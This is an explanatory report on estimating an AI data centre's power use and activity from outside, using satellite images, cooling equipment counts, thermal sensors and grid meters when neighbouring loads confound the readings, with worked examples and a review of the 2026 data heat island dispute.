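# Inferring one AI training facility's activity from satellite or grid data when other loads are nearby

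## What would an outside observer be trying to infer, and from which measurements?

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a group of buildings, full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. To train a model, thousands of chips process a large body of data in steps, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each one. Running the finished model to answer users is called serving, or "inference" in much of the literature. An AI training facility is a data centre that trains models, though it can also serve them.

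An outside observer has no access to an AI training facility's computers and has to infer its activity from physical evidence, such as satellite images, gas plumes and electricity grid readings. This would be fairly simple for an isolated site with its own power line. But many sites are close to other data centres, factories or towns, so the measurements also include some of their heat, gas emissions or electricity use.

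### Where the electricity goes

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from a research group that catalogues these sites, compares the electricity use of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, when fully built, with that of the city of Seattle, which uses about 1 gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) on average. Most of the electricity in an AI data centre goes to the computing equipment. One rack of 72 AI chips, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data centre that does no AI work.

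Nearly all of that power leaves the site as heat. Resistance in the chips' circuits turns electrical energy into heat, and the signals that leave through network cables carry a negligible share. The energy used by pumps and fans also becomes heat, through friction. Over a day or so, the heat leaving the site therefore matches the electricity entering it. According to Epoch AI, a liquid takes the heat from metal plates on the chips and passes it to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Cooling towers release much of the heat in water vapour, which remote measurements can miss because it does not show up as a hot surface. Those measurements can also include waste heat from generators if the site burns gas to make its own electricity.

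Facility power is all the electricity a site draws at a given moment, and IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with a facility power of 300 MW and a PUE of 1.25 has 240 MW of IT power and uses the other 60 MW for cooling, wiring losses and everything else. An outside observer can measure facility power at best, and PUE varies. If a heatwave raised this site's PUE to 1.35 while IT power stayed the same, facility power would rise to 324 MW, and the observer could easily mistake the extra 24 MW for more computing.

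### Four claims of rising difficulty

"The site is active" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

An outside observer can most easily infer that the site exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard ordinary satellite photographs as ready for this use, with cooling equipment as perhaps the best clue that a large building is a data centre rather than another kind of plant. They doubt that photographs can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. An observer can also use the cooling equipment to estimate capacity, the most power the site could use, but actual use may be lower because a site can stand half empty for months after its chillers arrive.

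It is harder to infer that the site is switched on. Scher and Thiergart suggest thermal imaging, because a working data centre's chips never stop and its temperature may therefore stay within a narrow range all day. The evidence can be quite crude. An observer can look for a cooling plant that is clearly warmer than it was last month, without converting degrees into megawatts. But steadiness alone is weak evidence of what is inside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and continuous-process factories also have flat electricity use.

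To claim that the site draws a certain amount of power, the observer needs a calibrated instrument and a way to remove the neighbours' loads from the reading. The observer can then use the power figure to make a rough estimate of computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 240 MW of IT power would supply about 185,000 of them. They also cite evidence that computing per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, so two sites with equal power but chips three years apart in age would differ about fourfold in computing capacity.

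The hardest claim to establish is that the site is training a model. The same chips can draw similar power while they serve users, so the observer has to look for a pattern in how power varies over time. In large training runs, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results roughly once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for that rhythm and tested it on simulated data. They caution that a meter detects "a periodic schedule, not training itself", because other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector.

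A site that trains must draw power, be switched on and exist. None of this works backwards.

### What the instrument records

The same equation describes every kind of measurement in this field:

**reading = target's contribution + sum of neighbours' contributions + noise**

Each source's contribution to a measurement depends on the source's activity and on how strongly the instrument responds to it. A substation meter responds equally to every megawatt behind it, but a satellite pixel that covers half a cooling plant and half a car park records a blend of both (a mixed pixel). For a gas sensor, the wind determines how much of each chimney's output arrives. Kimpson and colleagues write a similar equation for their simulated meter, with interference and noise added to the power of one facility, but they assume the meter is on that facility's own supply. For an outside observer, interference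 is usually the largest of the three terms.

Later sections base their calculations on a hypothetical example in which four loads share one substation. The observer wants to know about site A. The other three are confounding loads, meaning neighbours whose signals mix with site A's and could be mistaken for it.

| Load (hypothetical) | Facility or site power | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, the target data centre | 300 MW | Nearly constant from hour to hour |
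| Data centre B | 250 MW | Nearly constant from hour to hour |
| Steel mill C | 150 MW on average | Swings widely as furnaces start and stop |
| Town D | 200 MW on average | Low at night, high in the evening |
| Total at the substation | 900 MW | |

Site A accounts for a third of the total load. Suppose the substation reading drops by 150 MW one morning. Site A may have gone to half power, or the mill may have closed for maintenance while Site A ran as usual, and the total would be the same in either case.

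It is tempting to ask for a better meter. Say the observer's meter is accurate to 0.2% of the total, or 1.8 MW, and the observer can estimate the neighbours' combined 600 MW to within 10%, or 60 MW. The estimate for site A is the reading minus the estimate for the neighbours, so it takes on both errors. If they are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.8² + 60²) ≈ 60.03 MW

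A meter ten times as accurate would cut the meter error to 0.18 MW, but the combined error would fall by only about 27 kilowatts, to 60.0003 MW. That is still a fifth of site A's power. Averaging over a longer period has the same weakness, because it reduces random noise but not the uncertainty about the neighbours' power use.

An observer with no estimate of the neighbouring loads is worse off. A total of 900 MW is consistent with site A drawing 300 MW, and equally consistent with site A drawing 250 MW and the mill 200 MW. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even a perfect meter could not single out one explanation. The observer needs a different kind of information. A satellite image with higher resolution may put site A and the mill in separate pixels, which more precise measurements of the same pixels would not do. A meter at the point of interconnection, where the facility's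 wiring joins the public grid, would record only site A. Without either, the observer has to estimate what the surroundings contribute and subtract it. This is called background correction, and the result can be no better than that estimate.

### Who wants to know

Grid operators have the easiest access to measurements and a fairly narrow question to answer. They can meter their large customers directly, so they seldom doubt that a facility exists or how much power it draws on average. But an operator who sees fast power swings on a shared line still needs to know which customer is causing them. Kimpson and colleagues note that data centre and grid operators already treat the swings from training as an engineering control problem. Epoch AI also describe how some data centres agree to cut their load at peak demand in return for a connection, and an operator has reason to check that they do.

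Analysts who compare the computing capacity of companies or countries have far less information. They work from permits, company documents and satellite images, and Epoch AI concede that even after a data centre is finished, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using its computers.

Most writing about remote measurement concerns a third user, a state that wants to check whether another state is keeping to an agreement on AI. The technical question matters even without such an agreement. The proposals differ on how much a distant instrument could detect.

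Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are the most hopeful. They list satellites and energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without the other side's permission. They consider infrared images especially promising because heat is hard to mask. Energy data could come from espionage or from devices that sense activity on the grid, and an analyst could convert the energy that reaches a data centre into an approximate number of computing operations. They accept that such coarse figures may reveal only large violations. But the conversion requires a reasonably accurate energy figure for that one data centre, which an observer of site A lacks. Their list of evasion techniques includes putting a data centre inside a power plant, where the plant would confound the measurements.

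Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, because a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and several such clusters in different places could share one training run. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards, though they think a search for data centres might work if the only sites that mattered were those with more than about 50,000 chips. For sites that inspectors can enter, they propose "power accounting", which compares the power the declared chips should draw with the power the site does draw, and treats any excess as a sign of undeclared chips. They warn that this comparison becomes difficult where a building contains both old and new chips, or both AI and other chips.

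In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images as a supplement, useful for finding hidden sites that inspectors can then visit. Their scheme relies much more on power measurement, but with meters inside the data centre, perhaps one per chip, or one per rack if the inspecting side accepts wider margins of error. Meters placed there don't pick up nearby loads such as a steel mill. They also judge that high-level measurements such as power draw, used to tell AI development from serving, are too coarse to fully meet any of their verification goals without finer methods.

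The proposals that rely most on power data also assume enough access to the facility that nearby loads don't matter. That assumption is sensible for a treaty, but it leaves an outside observer with little guidance.

### Finding a site and reading a site

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption, and the survey classes both as ways to detect hidden capacity. Their usefulness for this depends mainly on how small a facility can be before it can't be told apart from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put that limit at around 10 MW for satellites, based on a single test of one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Site A is thirty times larger than this limit, so its existence would hardly be in dispute.

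Measuring the activity of a known site is a different task from searching for secret data centres. A searcher can be misled by facilities that look like data centres. US energy officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW, and any of them could cause a false alarm. For an observer of site A, a mine 500 kilometres away doesn't matter, but a steel mill next door can ruin the measurement, even though nobody would mistake it for a data centre.

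An observer of a known site can estimate the neighbours' 600 MW directly from readings taken before site A opened or during a week when it was shut. The estimate becomes outdated as data centre B adds servers or the mill changes its shifts, so the observer has to keep updating it.

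## What does the visible equipment say about a facility's power?

An observer without a meter can estimate a data centre's power by counting the machinery outside it. Cooling equipment is the most useful part to count because it has to remove nearly all of the site's power as heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that the chillers are also hard to hide. The hub is a public database of large AI sites, and most of its power estimates start from satellite photographs of cooling fans.

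### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the type of cooling. From above, an air-cooled chiller looks like a box with rows of small fans on top. The chillers at Stargate Abilene have 24 fans each. A cooling tower has a few much larger fans. To count the small fans, the analyst needs images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor area of each unit. Epoch AI compared these features with manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts cooling capacity from them. Chillers and cooling towers have separate versions. Two formulas convert cooling into power:

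**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must remove along with heat from the computers. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity, while the ordinary figure is an average over a period. Epoch AI expect the peak figure to be slightly higher because cooling demand is highest on hot summer days. Unless they have better evidence, they assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

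Suppose that site A, the target in the hypothetical example, has 220 chillers and that the model predicts 1.5 MW of cooling for each, or 330 MW in total. Dividing by an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT capacity of 300 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.35 gives a facility capacity of 405 MW. Site A draws only 300 MW, so about a quarter of its facility capacity is idle, which can't be seen in the photograph.

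### The Google Omaha check

Epoch AI illustrate the model with one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. Epoch AI compare this with the water flow in a permit document, 144,480 US gallons a minute. By an industry rule of thumb, a cooling tower removes about 4.4 kilowatts of heat for every 3 gallons a minute:

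144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 211,700 kW, or 211.7 MW

The two results appear to cover different equipment, although they differ by less than 1%. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft permit document from Nebraska's environment agency, gives 144,480 gallons a minute as the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Seven towers would have half that flow, equivalent to about 106 MW. If the model's figure covers only seven towers, it is about twice the figure based on the permit.

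Other evidence favours the lower figure. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, gives each building 79 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, each building would draw at most about 95 MW and would need far less than 210 MW of cooling. NDEE also lists 81 large diesel generators for the two buildings. If these turn about 40% of their fuel energy into electricity, they could supply a total of roughly 236 MW, or 118 MW per building. The lower figure is still uncertain because the rule of thumb assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower, and a larger drop would remove more heat from the same flow.

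If this is a mistake, it happened because someone matched a number for two buildings to a photograph of one, not because the image was blurred or a fan was miscounted.

### How large the errors are

According to Epoch AI, manufacturers' specifications imply that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but it says it has not seen errors that large in practice. It describes its estimates as near-perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, though Omaha may well be one of the two. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

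That range may understate the error at a new site, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the tuning. A more cautious figure from the same source is that 80% of IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For site A, an estimate of 300 MW would then mean an 80% chance that the true value is between about 214 and 420 MW.

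Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 GW. Epoch AI rejected this as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The error was easy to catch because it was so large, but an overestimate of 50% might have gone unnoticed.

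Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover the standard building of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. This type of building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

### Why the result is a ceiling

Cooling equipment is sized for the hottest day and the fullest load, so counting it gives the most power a site could use. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database (96 at the latest count) use on average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If that holds for site A, the 405 MW estimate implies an average draw of 243 to 324 MW. Applying the factor of 1.4 in both directions widens the range to roughly 175 to 450 MW. A photograph would still show 220 chillers if site A fell to half power for a morning.

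Capacity is easily confused with actual power use. The page with the 60–80% figure also describes Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana as "drawing 1,037 MW", though that number is its IT capacity. Epoch AI write in their methodology that newly installed cooling equipment "indicates how much IT power is really being used today", with wide error bars. This overstates what the equipment shows, because it may not yet have any chips to cool.

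An upper limit on power is still good evidence against an exaggerated claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk presented Colossus 2, his company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, as a running 1 GW facility. Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that Epoch AI had estimated only about 350 MW of cooling capacity there. Even if that estimate was too low by a factor of two, the site could have removed no more than 700 MW of heat.

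By June the site had grown, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares three estimates of its capacity. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW, while a company filing implied at least 830 MW of server power. The agreement makes it more likely that the capacity is real, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity xAI was using, since the cooling and turbine figures only indicate how much power the site could support.

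### Spinning fans and parked cars

Some satellite images show signs that a facility is operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites coloured motion artefacts on many cooling fans, together with cars at the building entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings at Meta's Eagle Mountain data centre in Utah are operational. Many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blade leaves coloured fringes in the image.

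Moving fans are much better evidence of activity than parked vehicles. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a US research and policy organisation, counts vehicles as a weak sign because they show only that staff are probably on site. Builders and technicians also park at unfinished data centres. A moving fan shows that the cooling system was running, though possibly for a test.

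Neither sign shows how much of its capacity the site is using. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images cannot show fan speed. The share of fans in motion also doesn't indicate the share of capacity in use. A fan's power consumption rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so operators often save electricity by running all the fans slowly instead of a few at full speed. Epoch AI's figure of 133 MW for Eagle Mountain's IT power is therefore still an estimate of capacity, with or without the fringes.

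Timing is another weakness. High-resolution images are sporadic, as Epoch AI acknowledge, and the free images that arrive about every three days are too coarse to show fans. Their Omaha entry has five high-resolution images for a project that began in 2021. When they have no image from the right time, Epoch AI infer from the state of construction that a building is operational. They date the start of operations at Omaha's first building to April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and its outdoor equipment had looked finished for five. They sometimes also use drone video and thermal images, which can give more direct evidence of operation.

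### Whose chillers are they?

When other loads are nearby, a sharp photograph has an advantage over a substation meter because it shows pieces of equipment separately. An observer can see two distinct rows of chillers and easily tell both from a steel mill's furnace hall, but still has to decide which row belongs to which data centre.

Several companies can have data centres in the same area, as in New Albany, Ohio. While searching a business park there for one of the sites of Prometheus, a large Meta data centre, Epoch AI came across new AWS and Microsoft sites. Prometheus is itself spread out. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, describe it as a mixture of weatherproof tents, Meta's own buildings and colocation facilities, which are data centres that rent space to other companies. To estimate its capacity, Epoch AI combined images of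 cooling equipment with land use maps and gas turbine permits. They generally treat buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator, so a competitor's buildings can stand among them.

Assigning chillers to the wrong facility can cause as large an error as a flawed cooling model. Suppose an observer assigns 220 chillers to site A, but 40 of them serve data centre B next door. Site A's IT capacity is then about 245 MW instead of the estimated 300 MW, and the observer has underestimated B's capacity by about 55 MW. A sharper image would not correct this error, because the observer had already counted the chillers correctly.

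Dated images can help distinguish a data centre's equipment from its neighbours', because equipment that was on the land before construction began probably belongs to someone else. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, for instance, an image from before the main construction shows a utility company's power station next to the data centre site. But older equipment can also supply a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists identified three substations around Colossus 1, xAI's older site in Memphis, one of which was there before xAI arrived. According to the city's utility, that old substation supplied xAI with 8 MW and a new one supplied 142 MW. Ignoring the old substation would have slightly underestimated xAI's supply, but assigning all of its output to xAI might have included other customers' power. The Federation warns that substations beside a data hall may serve unrelated facilities,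 and the cables that would show which facilities they serve are often underground.

Gas turbines can be even harder to assign. Epoch AI notes that the turbines powering Colossus 2 stand across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025), xAI rents turbines from Solaris and planned to hold 900 MW of them through a joint venture majority-owned by Solaris. An observer who searched only Tennessee's records, or only for turbines that xAI owned, could miss most of the site's power supply. Pooling the Memphis sites would cause a different error, because their power supplies differ. *Colossus 1 & 2*, from the data vendor Cleanview, puts on-site generation at about 198 MW for the first and 1,300 MW for the second, with 300 MW of grid power at the first only.

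Permits can help establish ownership, provided the observer recognises the applicant. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment announced a proposed permit for 24 more cooling towers at Google's Omaha site. The notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, is named after the applicant, and a search for Google's name would not find it.

When tenants share a building, one set of chillers may serve all of them. The rooftop fans then indicate the building's total power but not each tenant's share, and a permit for the cooling plant can't supply that breakdown. Chip ownership doesn't reliably identify the user either. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of that site's chips, but Anthropic has had the use of all the site's computing capacity since an agreement in May 2026. Epoch AI lists three users at Colossus 2. Rooftop equipment doesn't reveal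 such contracts. They don't affect an estimate of the facility's power, but they matter a great deal for attributing that power to one AI company.

### The dispute over satellite images

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to a summary of their argument by the Federation of American Scientists, it is difficult to determine the number and type of chips or the power consumption from an image. The Federation concedes that images cannot show chips, but defends their use as an independent check on construction and visible infrastructure, and as a basis for broad estimates of capacity.

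Most of the original objection still stands. Heim and Pilz doubted that images could reveal power consumption, and Epoch AI's cooling model gives only an upper limit on it, though the model has made capacity easier to estimate. Chip types are no easier to see than they were in 2024. When Epoch AI lacks direct information about them, it infers the likely type from records of which company owned which chips at the time.

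The stronger of the Federation's two case studies concerns construction. In October 2024, Khazna, an Emirati data centre company, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility in Ajman, which would open by the third quarter of 2025. A satellite image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site, which supports the claim that work had begun. In a press release of 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion around August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, the facility could not have opened on schedule, and by then Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

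Colossus 1 is a test of how well images reveal equipment and capacity. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The images were clearly good enough to count turbines, but a count doesn't show which ones are burning gas. According to the Federation, Epoch AI's power estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, in line with a published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide would also have agreed with 220 or 480 MW. The case study is also not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because its author had helped to annotate Epoch AI's satellite images.

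The Federation acknowledges other limits. Clouds can hide a site, recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and some chillers are indoors. It also judges ordinary satellite images to be better suited to following construction than operation, because the outside of a finished data centre changes little.

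## How is one facility's heat separated from its surroundings?

An ordinary photograph of site A looks much the same whether the site draws 30 MW or 300 MW. A thermal image might differ, because the site gives off ten times as much heat at 300 MW. But only a small part of that heat reaches the sensor, mixed with heat from sunlit roofs, roads and the neighbours' machinery.

### What a thermal sensor records

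Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. A thermal sensor measures the strength of this radiation, or radiance, usually at wavelengths of about 8 to 12 micrometres, where clear air is nearly transparent. Software then calculates the surface temperature that would produce that radiance. The result is the temperature of the topmost surface in view, such as a roof or fan guard. The air above it and the rooms below it may be much warmer or cooler.

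This suits a sunlit field better than a data centre, which loses most of its heat through moving air or evaporating water. Arizona State University researchers found that air-cooled condensers blow out air 14 to 25°F (about 8 to 14°C) warmer than the surrounding air (ASU News, *Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). This warm air drifts downwind over neighbouring areas. Most of it is transparent to a satellite's sensor, which records the equipment underneath.

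A rough calculation shows how much heat the satellite misses. Suppose a fan deck, the surface through which the fans blow air upwards, covers 500 square metres. The air leaves at 3 metres a second and is 10 K warmer than its surroundings (a difference of 1 K is the same as 1°C). Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 K takes about 1,200 joules, so the air carries away:

500 m² × 3 m/s × 1,200 J/m³K × 10 K = 18 MW

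If the deck itself is also 10 K warmer than its surroundings, each square metre radiates about 60 watts extra. The whole deck then radiates an extra 0.03 MW, less than 0.2% of the heat in the air. Cooling towers radiate an even smaller share of their heat, because they also release heat in water vapour.

The deck's temperature still indicates something about the other 99.8%, but it depends on airflow as well as load. If the load doubles and the fans move twice as much air, the exhaust stays 10 K warmer than its surroundings. An operator who speeds up the fans as the load rises can therefore double the site's power with hardly any change in a thermal image.

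### Mixed pixels

Most thermal pixels are much larger than a fan deck. For temperature differences of a few degrees, a mixed pixel records roughly the average of what it covers, weighted by area:

**pixel temperature ≈ f × target temperature + (1 − f) × background temperature**

Here f is the fraction of the pixel that the target fills. The 500 square metre deck fills 5% of a pixel measuring 100 m by 100 m, so its extra 10 K raises the pixel's temperature by only 0.5 K. A car park that fills half the pixel and is 1 K warmer than the grass around it has the same effect, as does a fan deck twice as large but only 5 K warmer than its surroundings. A single temperature reading isn't enough to distinguish these cases, however precise it is.

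Sunlight makes site A's heat harder to detect. If the site covers one square kilometre, its 300 MW averages 300 watts per square metre, while clear midday sunlight delivers about 1,000. The sun also heats surfaces directly, whereas most of site A's heat leaves in the air. A roof that reflects half of the sunlight, on land that used to reflect a fifth, absorbs 300 watts per square metre less at midday than the land did. That reduction equals all of the site's waste heat, so a new data centre can make its land cooler by day.

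### What the available satellites can see

*Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection and block-diagonal Gaussian process* (2026), a study of farmland, gives the thermal resolution and revisit time of the Landsat satellites. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) gives the same details for ECOSTRESS, a thermal sensor on the International Space Station. SatVu, a British company, sells much sharper thermal images from its HotSat satellites.

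| Sensor | Thermal pixel | Return to the same place | Local time of images | Effect of the example fan deck on a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 16 days for each satellite | About 10 am, with some night images | 0.5 K |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | About 4 days | Varies | 1 K |
| SatVu's HotSat | 3.5 m | Depends on orders and working satellites | Day or night | 10 K |

An observer using Landsat could easily miss a week-long shutdown, and clouds lengthen the gaps between usable images. ECOSTRESS returns more often but at different times of day, so the observer has to separate a change at the site from the normal daily rise and fall in temperature.

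Landsat's thermal images often come on a 30 m grid, which makes them look sharper than they are. Some methods do add detail. *30-meter Land Surface Temperature from Landsat via Progressive Self-Training Downscaling* (2026) combines the thermal data with maps of vegetation, water, buildings and terrain. This is a sensible way to estimate how temperature varies between a wood and a street, but it is much less useful for site A, because a map of buildings looks the same whether the servers are on or off.

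### Correcting for the air and the surface

To convert radiance into temperature, an analyst must correct for the atmosphere, which absorbs some of the surface's radiation and adds its own. The analyst also needs the surface's emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates compared with a perfect radiator at the same temperature. Vegetation and water have emissivities close to 1, but bare metal's is often far lower, so the metal looks colder than it is.

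An error of 0.01 in emissivity changes the calculated temperature by roughly 0.6 K, slightly more than the fan deck's effect on a Landsat pixel. Emissivity is hard to estimate for data centres because their roofs and cooling equipment combine metal, paint and plastic. *Global Warming In Ghana's Major Cities Based on Statistical Analysis* (2023) estimated emissivity from a vegetation index. That may be adequate for a region, but a bare metal chiller and a painted roof both lack vegetation and can have very different emissivities.

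The correction assumes that the air above the target is typical of the area and that the surfaces in the pixel are known. Moist exhaust from a neighbour's cooling tower can drift across the site and make the air there atypical. The surface assumption fails if the neighbour puts a shiny metal roof on a building that shares the pixel, because the pixel will appear to cool although nothing has changed at the target. If the surfaces stay the same, an observer can cancel most of the emissivity error by comparing two images of the same place.

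### Waiting until night

Taking the image at night removes direct sunlight, the largest source of confusion. Surface and air temperatures also track each other more closely at night, as *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* notes. By day they can differ substantially, especially over bare ground and in cities.

The observer still has to assume the surfaces have lost the heat they stored during the day. Concrete and asphalt release it for hours after sunset, so an image taken shortly before dawn is better than one from the evening. Landsat's night passes come at about 10 pm. ECOSTRESS sometimes passes before dawn, but not at regular times.

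A night image of site A would remove the sun's effect on the nearby car parks, but not the heat from the two largest industrial neighbours. Data centre B runs around the clock, and mill C may run its furnaces at night, when electricity is often cheaper.

### Subtracting a nearby surface

The observer can also subtract the temperature of a similar surface nearby, such as a warehouse roof, from that of the data centre's roof. If a warm night heats both roofs by 3 K, the difference between them stays the same. This works only if the reference surface responds to the weather as the data centre's roof would if the facility were switched off.

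*Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector*, a poster from the NASA-funded HAQAST programme, compares QTS Atlanta 1, a data centre in Georgia, with its surroundings using Landsat 8 thermal data from January to June 2022. The surrounding infrastructure was visibly cooler than the data centre, which the poster interprets as a sign of excess heat from the facility. That may be right, but a large dark roof could also look warmer than its surroundings in a mid-morning image. The poster gives no power estimate and does not compare the site with an idle building of the same type.

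Researchers looking for underground heat face a similar problem. *Geological interpretation of Mount Ciremai geothermal system from remote sensing* (2015), a study of an Indonesian volcano, used field temperatures at seven locations and the crater as references. It assumed that geothermal heat varies less over time than the background does. The same assumption could help an observer separate site A's heat from a background that changes with the sun and weather, but not from the heat of data centre B, which is just as steady. If A and B shared a pixel, an observer using this method would attribute B's heat to A.

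A neighbour can also heat the warehouse used as the reference. Suppose site A's pixel would normally be 0.5 K warmer than the warehouse, but exhaust from data centre B has warmed the warehouse by 0.2 K. The observer would measure a difference of only 0.3 K and underestimate site A's effect by 40%. A more distant warehouse would be less exposed to the exhaust but might have different weather.

### Before-and-after comparisons and the heat-island dispute

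A before-and-after comparison makes use of the site's own history. The observer measures how much the site warmed after it opened and subtracts the warming at places where nothing opened:

**effect = (after − before) at the target − (after − before) at comparison sites**

Suppose site A warms by 1.2 K and a group of warehouses warms by 0.9 K because the summer was hotter. The 0.3 K difference is the estimated effect of site A, assuming it would have warmed as much as the warehouses if it had not opened. If data centre B opened in the same month and its exhaust warmed site A's pixel by 0.2 K, only 0.1 K would come from site A.

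A public dispute in 2026 was largely about this kind of comparison. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) claimed in *The data heat island effect* that data centres warm the land around them by about 2°C on average. They used surface temperatures for 2004 to 2024, reconstructed on a 500 m grid, from MODIS, a NASA sensor with much larger thermal pixels than Landsat's. From a database of more than 11,000 data centres, they selected 8,472 outside dense urban areas to limit heat from other human activity. After they removed outliers and faulty data, 6,733 data points remained.

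Each site's temperature rise was its temperature in a given month minus its average over a baseline of preceding months, after removing seasonal variation. With a five-year baseline, the rise at opening averaged 2.07°C and ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C across sites. The average barely changed with baselines from one to ten years. The reported rise still averaged 1°C as far as 4.5 km away, with some effect up to 10 km away.

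If this warming were waste heat, an observer could detect a working data centre even with coarse pixels. But the formula has no comparison sites. The baseline test shows that the result doesn't depend on how many earlier months the baseline includes, but it doesn't show that the data centre caused the rise. Uptime Institute, a data centre advisory organisation, says the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to the cooling systems. Chris Preist of the University of Bristol, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C*, wanted follow-up research to distinguish the heat produced by computing from heat due to the building itself, which the sun also warms. David Smeulders of Eindhoven University of Technology thought the study seemed robust, according to IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026), but raised a similar doubt because large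 sites replace vegetation with buildings.

Two odd features of the results fit neither explanation. The temperature jumps when a data centre starts operating, although builders would have cleared the vegetation long before and operators usually install servers over months. No site cooled, although monthly surface temperatures vary enough from year to year that some of the thousands of sites should have been cooler than their baseline by chance.

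The reported reach is also hard to reconcile with the available energy. Ground that is 1 K warmer radiates about 6 watts more per square metre, so warming a circle with a radius of 4.5 km (about 64 square kilometres) by 1 K would add about 380 MW of radiation, not counting the heat that the ground passes to the air. That is more than site A's entire 300 MW, and most of the data centres in a database of 11,000 are far smaller.

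A later study in *Environmental Research Letters*, by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation, did use comparison sites. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes it for the journal's publisher. Jing examined 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centres near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, and analysed day and night separately. After a data centre opened, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler by day, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open fields they replaced. At night, the temperature directly over the facilities changed negligibly, and the whole cluster warmed by less than 0.3°C.

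Jing also tested sites in dry and continental climates. Night-time warming there began during construction, before the servers were running, and it matched the warming around ordinary developments such as warehouses. This early start is the strongest evidence against waste heat as the cause. Jing's energy calculation is further evidence, since the large regional rises would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

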